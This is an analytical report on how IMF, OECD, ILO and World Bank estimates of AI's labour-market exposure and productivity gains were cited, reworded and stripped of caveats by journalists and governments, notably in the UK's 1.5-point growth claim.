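At the IMF and World Bank annual meetings in Bangkok in October 2026, Georgieva described AI's effect on jobs as a "slow-moving tsunami", a phrase that made headlines such as The Irish Times' *'A slow-moving tsunami'* (2026). Reporters at the meetings described the effect with different degrees of certainty. Liu (2026), in *AI reshapes global labor market, opens new paths to entrepreneurship* for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reported that about 40 percent of jobs "could be affected by AI over time",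 by being augmented, downgraded or eliminated. Fore (2026), in Fortune magazine's *IMF chief warns AI's 'slow-moving tsunami' is coming*, wrote that 40 percent "will be augmented, downgraded, or eliminated". Geo News' *IMF says AI investment keeps global growth around 3%* (2026) described the tsunami as "expected to affect 40% of jobs".

Saying that all of these jobs will be augmented, downgraded or eliminated implies that none will stay as they are, though including a good outcome makes the claim sound careful. The note makes no such prediction, and its exposure measure leaves out adoption. Some highly exposed jobs may hardly change for years because employers don't buy the software.

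The largest error came from Daily Trust, a Nigerian newspaper. Its headline, preserved on allAfrica as *Ai to Affect 60 Percent of Global Jobs* (2026), applied the figure for advanced economies to the whole world. The article's first sentence gave the correct figure, 40 percent.

Three days after her appearance in Bangkok, Georgieva (2026) again used the 2024 note's term in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, writing that roughly 40 percent of jobs globally "are exposed to AI". She linked to the note and added that there was "no apparent impact on the job market" so far. Fore had linked the same figure to the *World Economic Outlook* that the IMF published that week. A reader who compared the two links could easily think that the IMF had made a new estimate in a flagship report that matched the old one.

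The share stayed at 40 percent between January 2024 and October 2026, even though AI improved greatly. This is probably because a measure with its cut-off at the median would give about the same share whatever AI could do. A listener who remembered the earlier speeches might instead conclude that AI's reach had not grown, or that the IMF had checked and confirmed the number.

### Why the low-income figure became 23 percent

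In Bangkok, according to allAfrica, Georgieva said AI could affect 23 percent of jobs in low-income countries. The figure in the 2024 note is 26 percent, which Georgieva had used in the AFP interview when the note came out. allAfrica's *Ai Skills Redraw the Global Labour Map*, a Tanzanian article from January 2026, gave 28 percent and credited it to the IMF's newer note on skills by Jaumotte and colleagues.

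Daily Trust did not explain the change to 23. IMF staff may have re-run the calculation with newer employment data or a different set of countries, which could raise or lower the share by a few points. Georgieva may have misspoken, or the reporter may have misheard. Without a published calculation, nobody outside the IMF can tell which happened.

The newspaper reported that Georgieva attributed the lower share in poor countries to slower adoption of AI there. That cannot be right for the 2024 figures, because the exposure index does not include adoption. Poor countries have a lower share because more of their people farm, build and sell things by hand. *Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), an IMF paper on sub-Saharan Africa, lists low adoption and the large share of employment in "low-exposure sectors such as agriculture" as separate reasons why the region's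 expected gains are small.

Under the note's method, exposure in African countries would rise only if workers moved from farms to offices, which normally takes decades. Policies that help African firms adopt AI tools faster would not raise it.

### How official documents name the source

Some officials received the figure directly from the IMF, which in September 2026 prepared a background paper for an informal meeting of EU finance ministers. The paper estimated that about 60 percent of workers in Europe's advanced economies are in occupations "highly exposed to AI", according to the Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *IMF tells EU ministers AI could boost growth but increase economic strains* (2026). This is close to the original wording and keeps the word "highly", which most speeches and headlines had dropped.

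Two official websites call the 2024 IMF Staff Discussion Note a report. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, correctly introduces it as "An IMF Staff Discussion Note" but then calls it "The report". The website of MDIA, Malta's digital innovation authority, carries the same introduction, but its link text is "2024 IMF Report". Someone who copies that text into a briefing will present a discussion note by eight authors as a report by the IMF. The *International AI Safety Report*, which a panel of experts writes with the backing of about 30 governments, has also used the 60 percent figure for advanced economies.

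The EU platform's summary also gets a finding wrong. It describes lower-skilled occupations as "much more likely to be impacted" by AI, but Cazzaniga and colleagues found that exposure rises with education. One of their main points was that this distinguishes AI from earlier automation. They did find that workers without a degree are less likely to move into jobs that AI would complement, which may be what the summary's writer had in mind. An official who used the summary to decide whom to retrain first could choose the wrong workers.

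Researchers at other institutions also cite the note. A working paper on generative AI and the US labour market by Raphael Auer, David Köpfer and Josef Švéda appears twice on RePEc's citation page for *Gen-AI*, because the BIS released it in 2024 and the Czech National Bank in 2025. A count of institutions citing the IMF's work would include both, although only one team cited it.

### Other measures of exposure

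Economists at the ILO got much smaller numbers. In a 2023 working paper, Paweł Gmyrek, Janine Berg and David Bescond used the language model GPT-4 to score how far it could perform the tasks of each occupation. They estimated that generative AI could automate most of the work in occupations that account for 2.3 percent of the world's jobs, and could assist people in another 13 percent. Gmyrek, Berg and other colleagues published a revised index in 2025, which also used a survey of workers in Poland and the opinions of experts. They found that one in four workers is in an occupation with some exposure, and 3.3 percent are in the most exposed category. Journalists could accurately report either figure.

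The OECD's *Employment Outlook 2023*, a flagship report, put 27 percent of jobs in its member countries in occupations at high risk of automation. The estimate covered robots and other technologies as well as AI, and relied on experts' judgement of which skills machines could replace. The highest-risk occupations included construction, farming and factory work, which are near the bottom of the IMF's list. The OECD's 27 percent at risk and the IMF's 60 percent exposed are largely different people, though an official who read both figures might think the smaller group was part of the larger one.

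Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and three co-authors used an absolute threshold in a 2023 preprint, which the journal *Science* published in 2024. They counted a task as exposed if a language model, alone or with software built on it, could at least halve the time the task takes without lowering quality. About 80 percent of American workers had at least 10 percent of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent had at least half. This measure can rise as AI improves, because a task that GPT-4 could not speed up in 2023 may meet the threshold with a newer model. However, updating it requires rating the tasks again, and the result depends on the raters' opinion of what software might be built.

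The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* used a narrower concept again, exposure to automation by generative AI. It found that jobs in high-income countries were more than three times as likely to be exposed as those in low- and middle-income countries, according to *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality* (Roy, 2026). *AI threatens jobs mainly in wealthy countries, World Bank report shows* (Kitson, 2026) put the share in rich economies at about 14.2 percent and described those jobs as "under threat".

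| Estimate | What it counts | Rich countries (percent of jobs) | World (percent of jobs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cazzaniga and colleagues, IMF | Jobs in occupations with above-median exposure | 60 | Almost 40 |
| Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond, ILO, 2023 | Jobs that generative AI could mostly automate | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| Gmyrek and colleagues, ILO, 2025 | Jobs in occupations with some exposure to generative AI | 34 | 25 |
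| *Employment Outlook 2023*, OECD | Jobs in occupations at high risk from any automation | 27 | Not covered |
| Eloundou and co-authors, 2023 | Workers with at least half their tasks exposed | 19 (United States) | Not covered |
| *World Development Report 2026*, World Bank | Jobs exposed to automation by generative AI | 14.2 | Not shown |

For rich countries the results run from 5.5 to 60 percent. Most of this spread comes from different definitions, not uncertainty about a single quantity, so an average of the six numbers would be meaningless. The IMF figure closest in meaning to the World Bank's 14.2 percent is probably the 33 percent of jobs in advanced economies with high exposure and low complementarity, since both are meant to identify work that AI might replace. The IMF figure is still more than twice as large.

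### Do exposure indices predict what happens to jobs?

The most direct test so far covers the years before generative AI. In a 2025 article in *PNAS Nexus*, Morgan Frank, Yong-Yeol Ahn and Esteban Moro compared several AI exposure indices with records from American unemployment insurance offices from 2010 to 2020. No single index predicted which occupations had more unemployment or more people leaving their jobs, but a model that combined the indices did much better. Combining them would have added little if they all measured the same thing, so the result suggests that they differ on which jobs are exposed. The test doesn't show whether today's indices predict the effects of today's AI, but governments had already been using scores like these.

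More recent evidence gives more support to the idea that exposure matters. In a 2025 working paper, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University studied payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for many American employers. Since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to other occupations. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks, and was absent where they mostly used it for assistance. They used other exposure measures, including the one by Eloundou and her co-authors, so their result does not validate the IMF's index, but it does support the IMF's decision to separate jobs that AI might replace from jobs it might help.

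IMF staff have since tested that distinction. Jaumotte and colleagues found that the spread of AI skills is linked to lower employment in occupations with high exposure and low complementarity, the group most at risk according to the 2024 note. Georgieva (2026), in *New Skills and AI Are Reshaping the Future of Work*, reported that after five years, employment in vulnerable occupations was 3.6 percent lower in regions with high demand for AI skills than in regions with less. These regions may differ in other ways too, such as having more technology firms, so AI may not have caused the whole gap. The direction is consistent with the note, but the gap is much smaller than a reader might expect from "40 percent of jobs".

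Similarly, the IMF's research on Asia and the Pacific found that employers' demand for workers had fallen by about 10 percent in highly exposed occupations, as Georgieva reported in October 2026. Divya Kirti, an IMF economist who cited the same research in Bangkok, told Xinhua that employers still want people in these jobs but now look for workers who can use AI to do more. The 10 percent figure is about hiring, which can fall for some time before employment does, so it would fit with Georgieva's statement that the job market as a whole showed no apparent impact.

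### The case for using it as a rough guide

When the note came out, most studies of AI exposure covered only the United States, so a finance ministry in Colombia or South Africa had little evidence about its own workforce. The IMF's economists gave it an estimate made with the same method they used for other countries. Their main finding, that richer countries are more exposed, has also held up. The ILO's 2025 index has 34 percent of workers exposed in high-income countries and 11 percent in low-income ones. A joint ILO and World Bank working paper on 135 countries also found greater exposure in advanced economies, according to Digital Watch's *ILO and World Bank paper says GenAI may deepen labour-market divides*. Officials can reasonably rely on this ranking because teams that defined exposure differently agree on it.

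The note also found that jobs with high exposure and low complementarity are spread fairly evenly across the income scale, contrary to the common assumption that automation mainly threatens factory workers and the low-paid. Earlier waves of automation had mostly hit the middle. The most useful part for people who design training programmes may be the analysis of how workers changed occupations in Brazil and the UK. Among graduates who left these jobs for a different type of occupation, more than a third moved to one that AI is likely to complement. Workers without a degree were less likely to make that move. The conclusion that less educated clerical workers will need the most help does not depend on whether 40 percent is the right number.

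Used in this way, the index is about as reliable as the ranking behind it, which separates office work from manual work reasonably well but is less reliable for comparing two similar office jobs. The 40 percent figure is a poor guide to how many people will lose their jobs, how soon, or whether the risk has grown since 2024.

The group averages are also a weak basis for planning in individual countries. The highly exposed share ranged from about 4 to 46 percent among low-income countries and from about 46 to 78 percent among advanced economies. A ministry in a low-income country that planned around the group average of 26 percent could be wrong by about 20 points in either direction. A government with a detailed labour force survey can repeat the calculation for its own workers, as Cazzaniga and colleagues did for six countries, and see which occupations make up the total.

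## How did estimates of AI's effect on growth enter government plans?

Exposure scores are also the starting point for most estimates of how much AI will add to economic growth. Economists then have to estimate how much of the exposed work firms will find worth giving to AI and how much money that will save, and nobody knows either number yet. Published estimates of the added growth range from less than 0.1 percentage points a year to 1.5 or more. The British government cited the 1.5-point figure when it launched its AI plan in January 2025, and credited it to the IMF.

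### The formula

Most of the calculations have the same form:

gain in total factor productivity = share of tasks AI can affect × share of those tasks worth automating × average cost saving

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, so it rises when an economy gets more out of the same workers and machines. The formula relies on Hulten's theorem, under which a cost saving in one part of the economy raises TFP by the percentage saved multiplied by that part's share of GDP. For example, if bookkeeping makes up 2 percent of GDP and its costs fall by 10 percent, TFP rises by 0.2 percent. The theorem works well for small changes but is less accurate for large ones, because people and firms then change what they buy.

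The best-known application to AI is by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) estimated the gain from AI for the United States over ten years. It came out as a working paper in the spring, and the journal *Economic Policy* had put it online by October.

Acemoglu calculated the exposed share from the ratings by Eloundou and her co-authors. He counted a task only if AI could affect more than half of its activities, weighted occupations by wages, and got 20 percent. For the share worth automating, he used the 23 percent estimate from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images) by Maja Svanberg and colleagues. Multiplying the two gives 4.6 percent of GDP.

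He estimated the cost saving by averaging the results of two experiments. People given ChatGPT finished short writing tasks about 40 percent faster, and customer service agents with an AI assistant worked about 14 percent faster, for an average of 27 percent. Wages are about 53.5 percent of costs in the industries concerned, so the saving in total costs is 0.27 × 0.535, or 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives 0.66 percent for the decade, or less than 0.07 percent a year.

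Acemoglu treated even this as an upper limit, because the experiments had tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Work with no clear measure of success, such as advising or hiring, is harder for AI to learn. He guessed that the labour saving on such work would be 7 percent, about half the figure for customer service. With 73 percent of the exposed tasks classed as easy, the ten-year gain falls to 0.53 percent.

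### Changing one input at a time

Acemoglu also published results for a labour saving of 36 percent, a figure that includes an experiment with programmers, and for a case where 30 percent of exposed tasks are worth automating. The other rows in this table apply his formula to different values. The 80 percent comes from *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, an IMF background paper by Bellon, Deb and colleagues (2026). It reported that estimates of the share of tasks AI could support range from 23 to 80 percent across studies.

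| Inputs | TFP gain over ten years (percent) |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's baseline: 20 percent exposed, 23 percent worth automating, 27 percent labour saving | 0.66 |
| Labour saving of 14 percent (customer service only) | 0.34 |
| Labour saving of 36 percent (all three experiments) | 0.89 |
| Labour saving of 56 percent (programming only) | 1.4 |
| 30 percent of exposed tasks worth automating | 0.9 |
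| All exposed tasks worth automating | 2.9 |
| 80 percent of tasks exposed | 2.7 |
| 80 percent exposed, all worth automating, 56 percent labour saving | 24 |

Changing any one input raises the estimated TFP gain to no more than 3 percent over a decade, but changing three together raises it to 24 percent because the inputs multiply. An economist who doubles Acemoglu's value for each of the three inputs will get an estimate eight times as large. Bellon and colleagues found that published estimates of the TFP gain over a decade range from below 1 percent to 35 percent.

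Acemoglu's weakest input is probably the 23 percent, which Svanberg and her colleagues described as the share worth automating at the costs of the time. They studied only computer vision, but Acemoglu applied the figure to every kind of AI for the next ten years. He acknowledged that this was "not an innocuous step" and explained that he had no other source. The cost of running AI models has fallen a long way since then. The experiments also used old models, with the programmers using a tool based on GPT-3 and the writers using ChatGPT-3.5. Both points suggest that his estimate is too low for today's AI.

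The inputs could also be too high. The experiments timed people on single tasks, while a firm that adopts AI has to reorganise work around it, which can take years. Acemoglu cited research suggesting that the gains from digital technology took at least two decades to appear. In the customer service experiment, the best fifth of agents did not improve.

He also left out some ways AI could raise growth, including new kinds of work and faster scientific research, because he thought large advances in science were unlikely within ten years. The best-known early evidence that AI speeds up research was an MIT student's preprint, which has since been withdrawn. But AI has advanced quickly in mathematics and software since 2024, so leaving research out is harder to justify than it was. Bellon and colleagues cite this omission as a reason current estimates could prove conservative.

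The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the formula with their own inputs in 2024 and estimated that AI would add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year to TFP growth, with a median of 0.68. Acemoglu's result is at the bottom of their range, and their median is about ten times as large.

### The estimates in the same unit

Estimates of growth from AI can differ because their authors disagree or only because they measure different things. Some are totals for a decade and others are annual, and they may measure TFP, labour productivity (output per worker or per hour) or GDP. When TFP rises, firms usually invest more, which raises labour productivity further. Acemoglu's simplest method of including this effect is to divide the TFP gain by one minus capital's share of income, which he put at 0.43. This turns his estimated TFP gain of 0.66 percent into a GDP gain of 1.16 percent.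 He pointed out that the extra output from investment does not make people better off in the same way, because they have to give up consumption to pay for the investment.

Acemoglu's paper was partly a reply to much larger forecasts. In 2023 the investment bank Goldman Sachs predicted that AI would raise American productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years. Those ten years begin once most firms have adopted AI, which is later than Acemoglu's starting point. The consulting firm McKinsey forecast as much as 3.4 percentage points of extra GDP growth a year in advanced economies, although that included other kinds of automation.

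OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) came out between these extremes. In *Miracle or Myth?*, a summary of their working paper of the same name, they estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the United States. They calculated the gain for each industry, then adjusted the total for two effects. Cheaper output in one industry lowers costs in the industries that buy from it, which raises the total. The other effect, named after the economist William Baumol, reduces the total because spending shifts toward work where productivity hardly improves. For example, if AI makes legal advice much cheaper but does nothing for plumbing, a growing share of spending goes to plumbing because people need only so much legal advice.

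A follow-up by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in countries such as the United States and the UK. The estimated gains were up to 50 percent lower in several other G7 countries.

The IMF's April 2024 *World Economic Outlook* included a signed box by IMF economist Marina Tavares with estimates for the UK and the world. A 2025 working paper by Florian Misch and other IMF economists covered Europe, and Bellon and colleagues used its range for the UK. In October 2026 Georgieva wrote that AI could add about half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next ten years.

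| Estimate | Where | Published figure | Labour productivity (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | United States | 1.5 points a year | 1.5 |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | United States | 0.66 percent TFP over ten years | 0.1 |
| Tavares, IMF, 2024 | UK | 0.9 to 1.5 percent a year | 0.9 to 1.5 |
| Tavares, IMF, 2024 | World | 0.1 to 0.8 percent a year | 0.1 to 0.8 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, OECD, 2024 | United States | 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP a year | 0.4 to 0.9 |
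| Filippucci and colleagues, OECD, 2025 | United States and UK | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| Misch and colleagues, IMF, 2025 | UK | 0.1 to 0.5 percent TFP a year | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| Georgieva, IMF, 2026 | World | About 0.5 points of growth a year | About 0.5 |

The last column uses Acemoglu's multiplier for his estimate and Misch's, and the OECD economists' conversion for theirs. Georgieva's post links to a source for the share of exposed jobs but not for the half-point figure. That figure is close to the middle of the range Tavares gave for the world in 2024. It may be the same estimate without the range, or it may come from newer work.

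The BIS is missing from the table because its economists did not estimate the productivity gain from AI. In a 2024 working paper, Iñaki Aldasoro, Sebastian Doerr, Leonardo Gambacorta and Daniel Rees modelled AI as a permanent rise in productivity, drawing on earlier studies of workers who used AI, and worked out how that rise would affect output and inflation. A report that cites the BIS paper as further evidence of large productivity gains counts those earlier studies again.

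### Which estimates depend on one another

Several teams have used the same inputs.

| Input | Where it comes from | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of which tasks AI can speed up | Eloundou and co-authors | Acemoglu; the OECD economists |
| Time saved with AI | Experiments in writing, customer service, programming and similar work | Acemoglu; the OECD economists |
| Task-based framework | Acemoglu, partly from work with Pascual Restrepo | Aghion and Bunel; the OECD economists; Misch and colleagues |
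| Exposure and complementarity of occupations | Felten and co-authors; IMF staff | The IMF's 2024 jobs note; Tavares |

In a policy brief based on the G7 paper, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues at the OECD write that they adapted Acemoglu's framework. Misch and colleagues at the IMF also used Acemoglu's approach to simulate their gains, so the IMF and OECD ranges for Britain are not fully independent. *The UK's £1 Trillion AI Opportunity Methodology*, from the consultancy BCG, describes a model that extends the framework with BCG's own exposure scores and produces 0.3 to 0.8 points a year for the UK.

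If Eloundou's raters overestimated what language models can do, Acemoglu's estimate and the OECD's are both too high. An official who saw that the OECD, the IMF and a consultancy all expected AI to add about half a point a year to growth might think three independent studies had reached the same result. The studies are less independent than that, though more so than the ones that reused Frey and Osborne's scores.

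Acemoglu and the OECD economists used the same task ratings and similar experiments, yet the OECD's range for TFP is about four to nine times his estimate. Most of the gap must therefore come from inputs they did not share, especially assumptions about how quickly firms will adopt AI. Filippucci and colleagues at the OECD concluded that the result depends mainly on the speed of adoption and on how many industries benefit. Both are guesses about the future, even when economists agree on which tasks are exposed to AI.

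### The UK's 1.5 percentage points

On 13 January 2025 Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, accepted all 50 recommendations of the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which the entrepreneur Matt Clifford had written for ministers. The UK government's press release, *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025), credited the IMF with an estimate that AI could raise productivity by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year "if AI is fully embraced". It put the value at up to £47 billion a year on average over a decade.

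The release did not name the IMF document, but it is almost certainly the box by Tavares. The box is about the UK and gives a range of 0.9 to 1.5 percent a year. The IMF's 2024 report on the British economy also referred readers to it on AI.

Tavares used a model of the British economy that she had developed with her colleagues Emma Rockall and Carlo Pizzinelli. They chose Britain because it is highly exposed to AI and has good data on what households own. In one scenario, AI greatly helps workers in jobs with high complementarity, and output eventually rises by almost 10 percent. The other scenario also assumes that AI raises productivity across the whole economy, and output rises by 16 percent and total factor productivity by almost 4 percent. The results came from the simulations in the IMF's 2024 jobs note, which is better known for its estimate that AI will affect almost 40 percent of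 jobs worldwide.

Tavares did not explain how gains of 10 and 16 percent became 0.9 to 1.5 percent a year, but spreading them over ten years gives almost exactly those numbers. If she did this, the government's 1.5 percent came from the more optimistic scenario, and part of the gain was due to the modellers' assumption about productivity.

It is also a figure for output. TFP in that scenario rises by less than 0.4 percent a year, and most of the rest comes from firms investing more. In Tavares's model, output rises four times as much as TFP. Acemoglu's multiplier would turn the same TFP gain into about 7 percent of extra output, less than half of the model's 16 percent. The 16 percent is the difference between the economy before AI and the economy after it has fully adjusted. Tavares wrote that the gains come "primarily in the first decade", so some arrive later, and the average gain over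 the first ten years should be a little below 1.5 percent a year.

When the government used the IMF's estimate, nobody outside the IMF could check the model behind it. The *World Economic Outlook* listed the paper on the model as unpublished, and the IMF released it as a working paper in April 2025, three months after the press release. Because the estimate had appeared in a flagship report, "the IMF estimates" was a fairer description than it would be for most working papers.

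The IMF did not rely on the estimate in its own forecast. Its 2024 report on Britain put long-term potential growth at 1.3 percent a year and treated a large gain from AI as a possible addition, with "high uncertainty" about its effect on productivity. An extra 1.5 points would have more than doubled that growth rate.

The description of the estimate changed several times. On the day the *Outlook* came out, Bloomberg's *IMF Expects UK Economy to Be Big Growth Winner From AI Boom* (2024) reported a prediction that AI "will increase" productivity by 0.9 to 1.5 percent a year. Williams (2024), in *IMF predicts AI could boost UK economic growth by 16%*, described a one-off rise in the size of the economy as a growth rate.

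Ministers were more careful at first. In a statement on the UK Parliament website in the summer of 2024, announcing that Clifford would write the plan, they warned that the impact "hinges on the wider development and adoption of AI" and that the gains could be gradual. The OECD's database of national AI policies repeats the British government's wording about the IMF estimate.

The January press release kept the condition about adoption and the words "as much as". It dropped the warning that gains could be gradual and the lower figure of 0.9, and it did not mention that its own figure came from one scenario in a model. It also included a promise of "more money in people's back pockets". Tavares had found that incomes would rise by about 2 percent for low-income workers and almost 14 percent for high-income workers, which would increase inequality.

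Ministers continued to use the figure for months. In April, Jones (2025) kept the condition about adoption in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to the House of Lords. In July, Livermore (2025), a Treasury minister, gave the condition as "if we embrace it fully and safely" in the answer *Business*, although Tavares's model did not include safety.

Clifford argued for investing in AI because he thought that preparing too little was much riskier than preparing too much, and that even today's AI would bring large benefits. His argument does not depend on the 1.5 points. The plan did use a growth figure of its own, up to £400 billion by 2030. The UK government's *Executive summary with introduction and next steps*, from a later study of AI skills, traces this figure to "Google's Impact in the UK 2023", a report by the consultancy Public First.

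### From percentage points to pounds

Britain's economy produces a little under £3 trillion a year. An extra 1.5 percent of that is roughly £43 billion, or £47 billion if the economy also grows a bit over the decade. The government's £47 billion therefore looks like the amount that AI would add in a single year. But the gains accumulate, so if productivity grew 1.5 points faster every year, output in the tenth year would be about 16 percent, or more than £400 billion, higher.

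By November 2025 the government was using the OECD's range instead. *Artificial Intelligence* (Lloyd, 2025), another written answer in the Lords, gave 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points, worth £55 billion to £140 billion in 2030. Although the growth rate was lower than in the earlier estimate, the sum was much larger because it combined several years of gains.

| Source | Highest growth estimate (points a year) | Highest money figure | What the money figure counts |
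|---|---|---|---|
| Press release, January 2025 | 1.5 | £47 billion | Apparently one year's addition to output |
| Ministers, from November 2025 | 1.3 | £140 billion | Extra output in 2030 after several years of gains |
| BCG | 0.8 | £1 trillion | All the extra output over a decade |

The forecast with the lowest growth rate has the highest figure in pounds, and ranking the three forecasts by pounds reverses their order by growth rate.

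The UK government's sourcing had improved by June 2026. Its *Interim government response to the AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026) cites the OECD paper and a page explaining the method in footnotes. That page, the government's *AI Skills Boost* explainer, shows how to present such an estimate honestly. It assumes that training 10 million workers would raise each worker's output, about £77,000 a year, by 1 percent. It puts the gain at over £7.5 billion a year and calls this figure "highly uncertain".

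The response still credits the estimate to the OECD rather than to the paper's four authors. The top of the range may also be slightly wrong. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* gives 0.4 to 1.2 points for Britain and ranks it second in the G7 behind the United States, so the 1.3 is probably the American figure.

### What the productivity data show so far

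Productivity growth across the OECD has been 1 to 1.5 percent a year in recent decades, according to Filippucci and colleagues, so even half a point more would be a large improvement. The top of the IMF's range for Britain, an extra 1.5 points, would match the computer boom in the United States. American output per hour grew by about 3 percent a year between 1995 and 2004, roughly twice as fast as in the two decades before. British output per hour has grown by around half a percent a year since the 2008 financial crisis.

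Firms have reported little effect so far. In a survey published in early 2026, Ivan Yotzov and colleagues asked almost 6,000 executives in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia about AI's effect on their firms. More than 80 percent said it had not changed productivity over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three, or a little under half a percentage point a year. This is close to Georgieva's figure, and it comes from executives instead of task ratings. But executives can misjudge their own plans, and many have probably read the same published forecasts.

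Bellon and colleagues reported that 34 percent of British businesses were using AI by mid-2025, almost double the 2023 share and close to the American and EU rates. The surveys behind these figures count a firm that uses AI to draft a few emails the same as one that has reorganised its work around it, so they are a weak guide to productivity.

National statistics cannot yet show which estimate is right. American productivity has grown by around 2 percent a year in the 2020s, somewhat faster than in the decade before, but its growth varies by a point or more from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. Acemoglu's estimated gain of 0.07 points a year would be too small to detect in such data, even if he is right. A steady gain of 1.5 points a year would be visible within a few years, so the highest forecasts are the easiest to test. GDP figures are harder to interpret, because spending on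 data centres raises GDP before AI makes anyone more productive. Georgieva also distinguishes the current investment boom from the later gain in productivity.

Newer estimates have not converged. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), the journal version of work by three of the OECD economists, estimates gains of up to 0.9 points of TFP a year for the United States, compared with 0.6 in 2024. The IMF's latest paper on Britain, co-written by Rockall, who helped build the model behind the 1.5, uses Misch's range of 0.1 to 0.5 percent a year. This range is for TFP and includes the 2024 scenario's TFP gain of just under 0.4 percent a year, so it does not mean the IMF has cut its estimate by two-thirds.

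Bellon and colleagues also estimated that, in their model, halving the regulatory obstacles to AI and training more people to use it would together raise the output gains by two-thirds. This estimate is more useful to a ministry than the 1.5 because it compares outcomes with and without the policies.

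## Why do disclaimers and caveats get lost in citation?

The British government's press release on AI credited the IMF with an estimate that a single economist had signed, and left out the lower end of her range. The 47 percent and 40 percent figures changed in similar ways as people passed them on. Four changes recur:

| Change | Who made it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The institution replaces the authors as the source | Journalists and officials | Haldane's use of the Oxford scores became "calculations by the Bank of England" |
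| The paper's status goes unmentioned | Officials citing at second hand | Malta's digital authority links to an IMF discussion note as "2024 IMF Report" |
| Conditions and ranges drop out | Authors, leaders and ministers | Kim quoted the World Bank's higher estimates without the lower ones |
| The verb becomes stronger | Leaders and press offices, then journalists | Jobs "susceptible" to automation became jobs it would wipe out |

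Writing "the IMF" for "eight IMF economists" encourages readers to trust a number too much, but using a stronger verb does more damage because it changes what the number means. The disclaimer covers only whose views the paper expresses, so a journalist who wrote that eight economists expect AI to eliminate 40 percent of jobs would comply with it and still misstate the finding.

### Who makes each change

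Caveats often start to disappear in the paper itself. The executive summary of the IMF's jobs note dropped the word "high" from its description of exposure. Frey and Osborne declined to make a forecast but offered a rough timeline in the same paper. Other papers leave out the caveats altogether. The academics who read samples of IMF working papers for the 2011 evaluation found that the conclusions of some weaker papers "lacked appropriate caveats", according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office.

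Two of the biggest changes in wording came from the World Bank's president and the IMF's own blog, which replaced "exposed" with "will affect". Leaders give speeches to persuade people to act, and "will" is more persuasive than "could, on purely technical grounds".

Journalists mostly repeated the wording they were given, although a few made it stronger. Research on health news shows a similar pattern. In a 2014 article in the *BMJ*, Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the research behind them and with 668 news stories. About 40 percent of the releases gave more direct advice than the research article. When a release exaggerated in this way, 58 percent of the news stories did too, compared with 17 percent when it did not. Press officers and journalists may be tempted to exaggerate the same findings, so the study cannot prove that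 the releases caused the exaggeration in the news.

Officials who cite a paper secondhand tend to omit its working-paper status and its range of estimates, because they copy from a website or press release that may have already left them out.

Knowing about the disclaimer does not always prevent these changes. A commentary on the IMF note, republished by the online magazine The Good Men Project, begins by announcing a new IMF report that says AI will affect 40 percent of jobs. This changes both the note's status and its verb, although the same writer later correctly explains that a Staff Discussion Note does not represent the IMF's formal view.

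### How officials read working papers

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's 2011 evaluation concluded that most country authorities and other readers saw working papers as final and as broadly representing the IMF's views. The evaluation drew on more than 350 interviews and separate surveys of government officials and IMF staff, but did not give a percentage. Its *Conclusions and Recommendations* adds that most authorities thought the IMF had closely reviewed its papers, "if not endorsed" them, and took the findings into account in policy analysis. The office called this a serious concern because the quality of many papers was below satisfactory.

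The notice on IMF working papers at the time was stricter than today's. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Research Annex 3*, it stated that the paper "should not be reported as representing the views of the IMF". Officials read the papers as the IMF's views anyway. The OECD and the ECB now use similar wording, and the IMF's experience gives little reason to expect it to work better for them.

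Some publications had no disclaimer. The evaluation's main text states that every research product carried one, but its annex shows that only about half of the IMF's regional reports did. Several of the others stated that they reflected the IMF's views. A general disclaimer on the IMF's website covered the reports without their own, but only a third of those had a link to it on their download page. The first staff position note, from the series that became Staff Discussion Notes, also had no disclaimer.

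Officials had some reason to read the papers this way, since many IMF economists did not plan to revise their papers and most had felt pressure to agree with the IMF. If an institution's research nearly always supports its policies, a notice that the views are the authors' own gives readers little information.

Some officials in advanced economies were more careful. In the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Relevance and Utilization*, they said that working papers often influenced their briefs to senior policymakers, but that they treated IMF research as the best statement of one point of view and consulted other sources. Officials in poorer countries often have fewer alternatives. About two-thirds of officials in countries eligible for the IMF's cheapest loans said its research had influenced policy, compared with a third in advanced economies. Many of the poorer countries were also borrowing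 from the IMF at the time, which gave them another reason to pay attention.

### Press coverage of unreviewed papers

Economics working papers get a fair amount of press attention. *What is the Media Impact of Research in Economics?* (2021) found that about one working paper in 11 received coverage from at least one of six major news outlets within a month of its release. Many readers may never see a later version. *Congestion on the Information Superhighway*, a study of a leading American working-paper series, found signs that working papers have largely taken over journals' role in spreading research.

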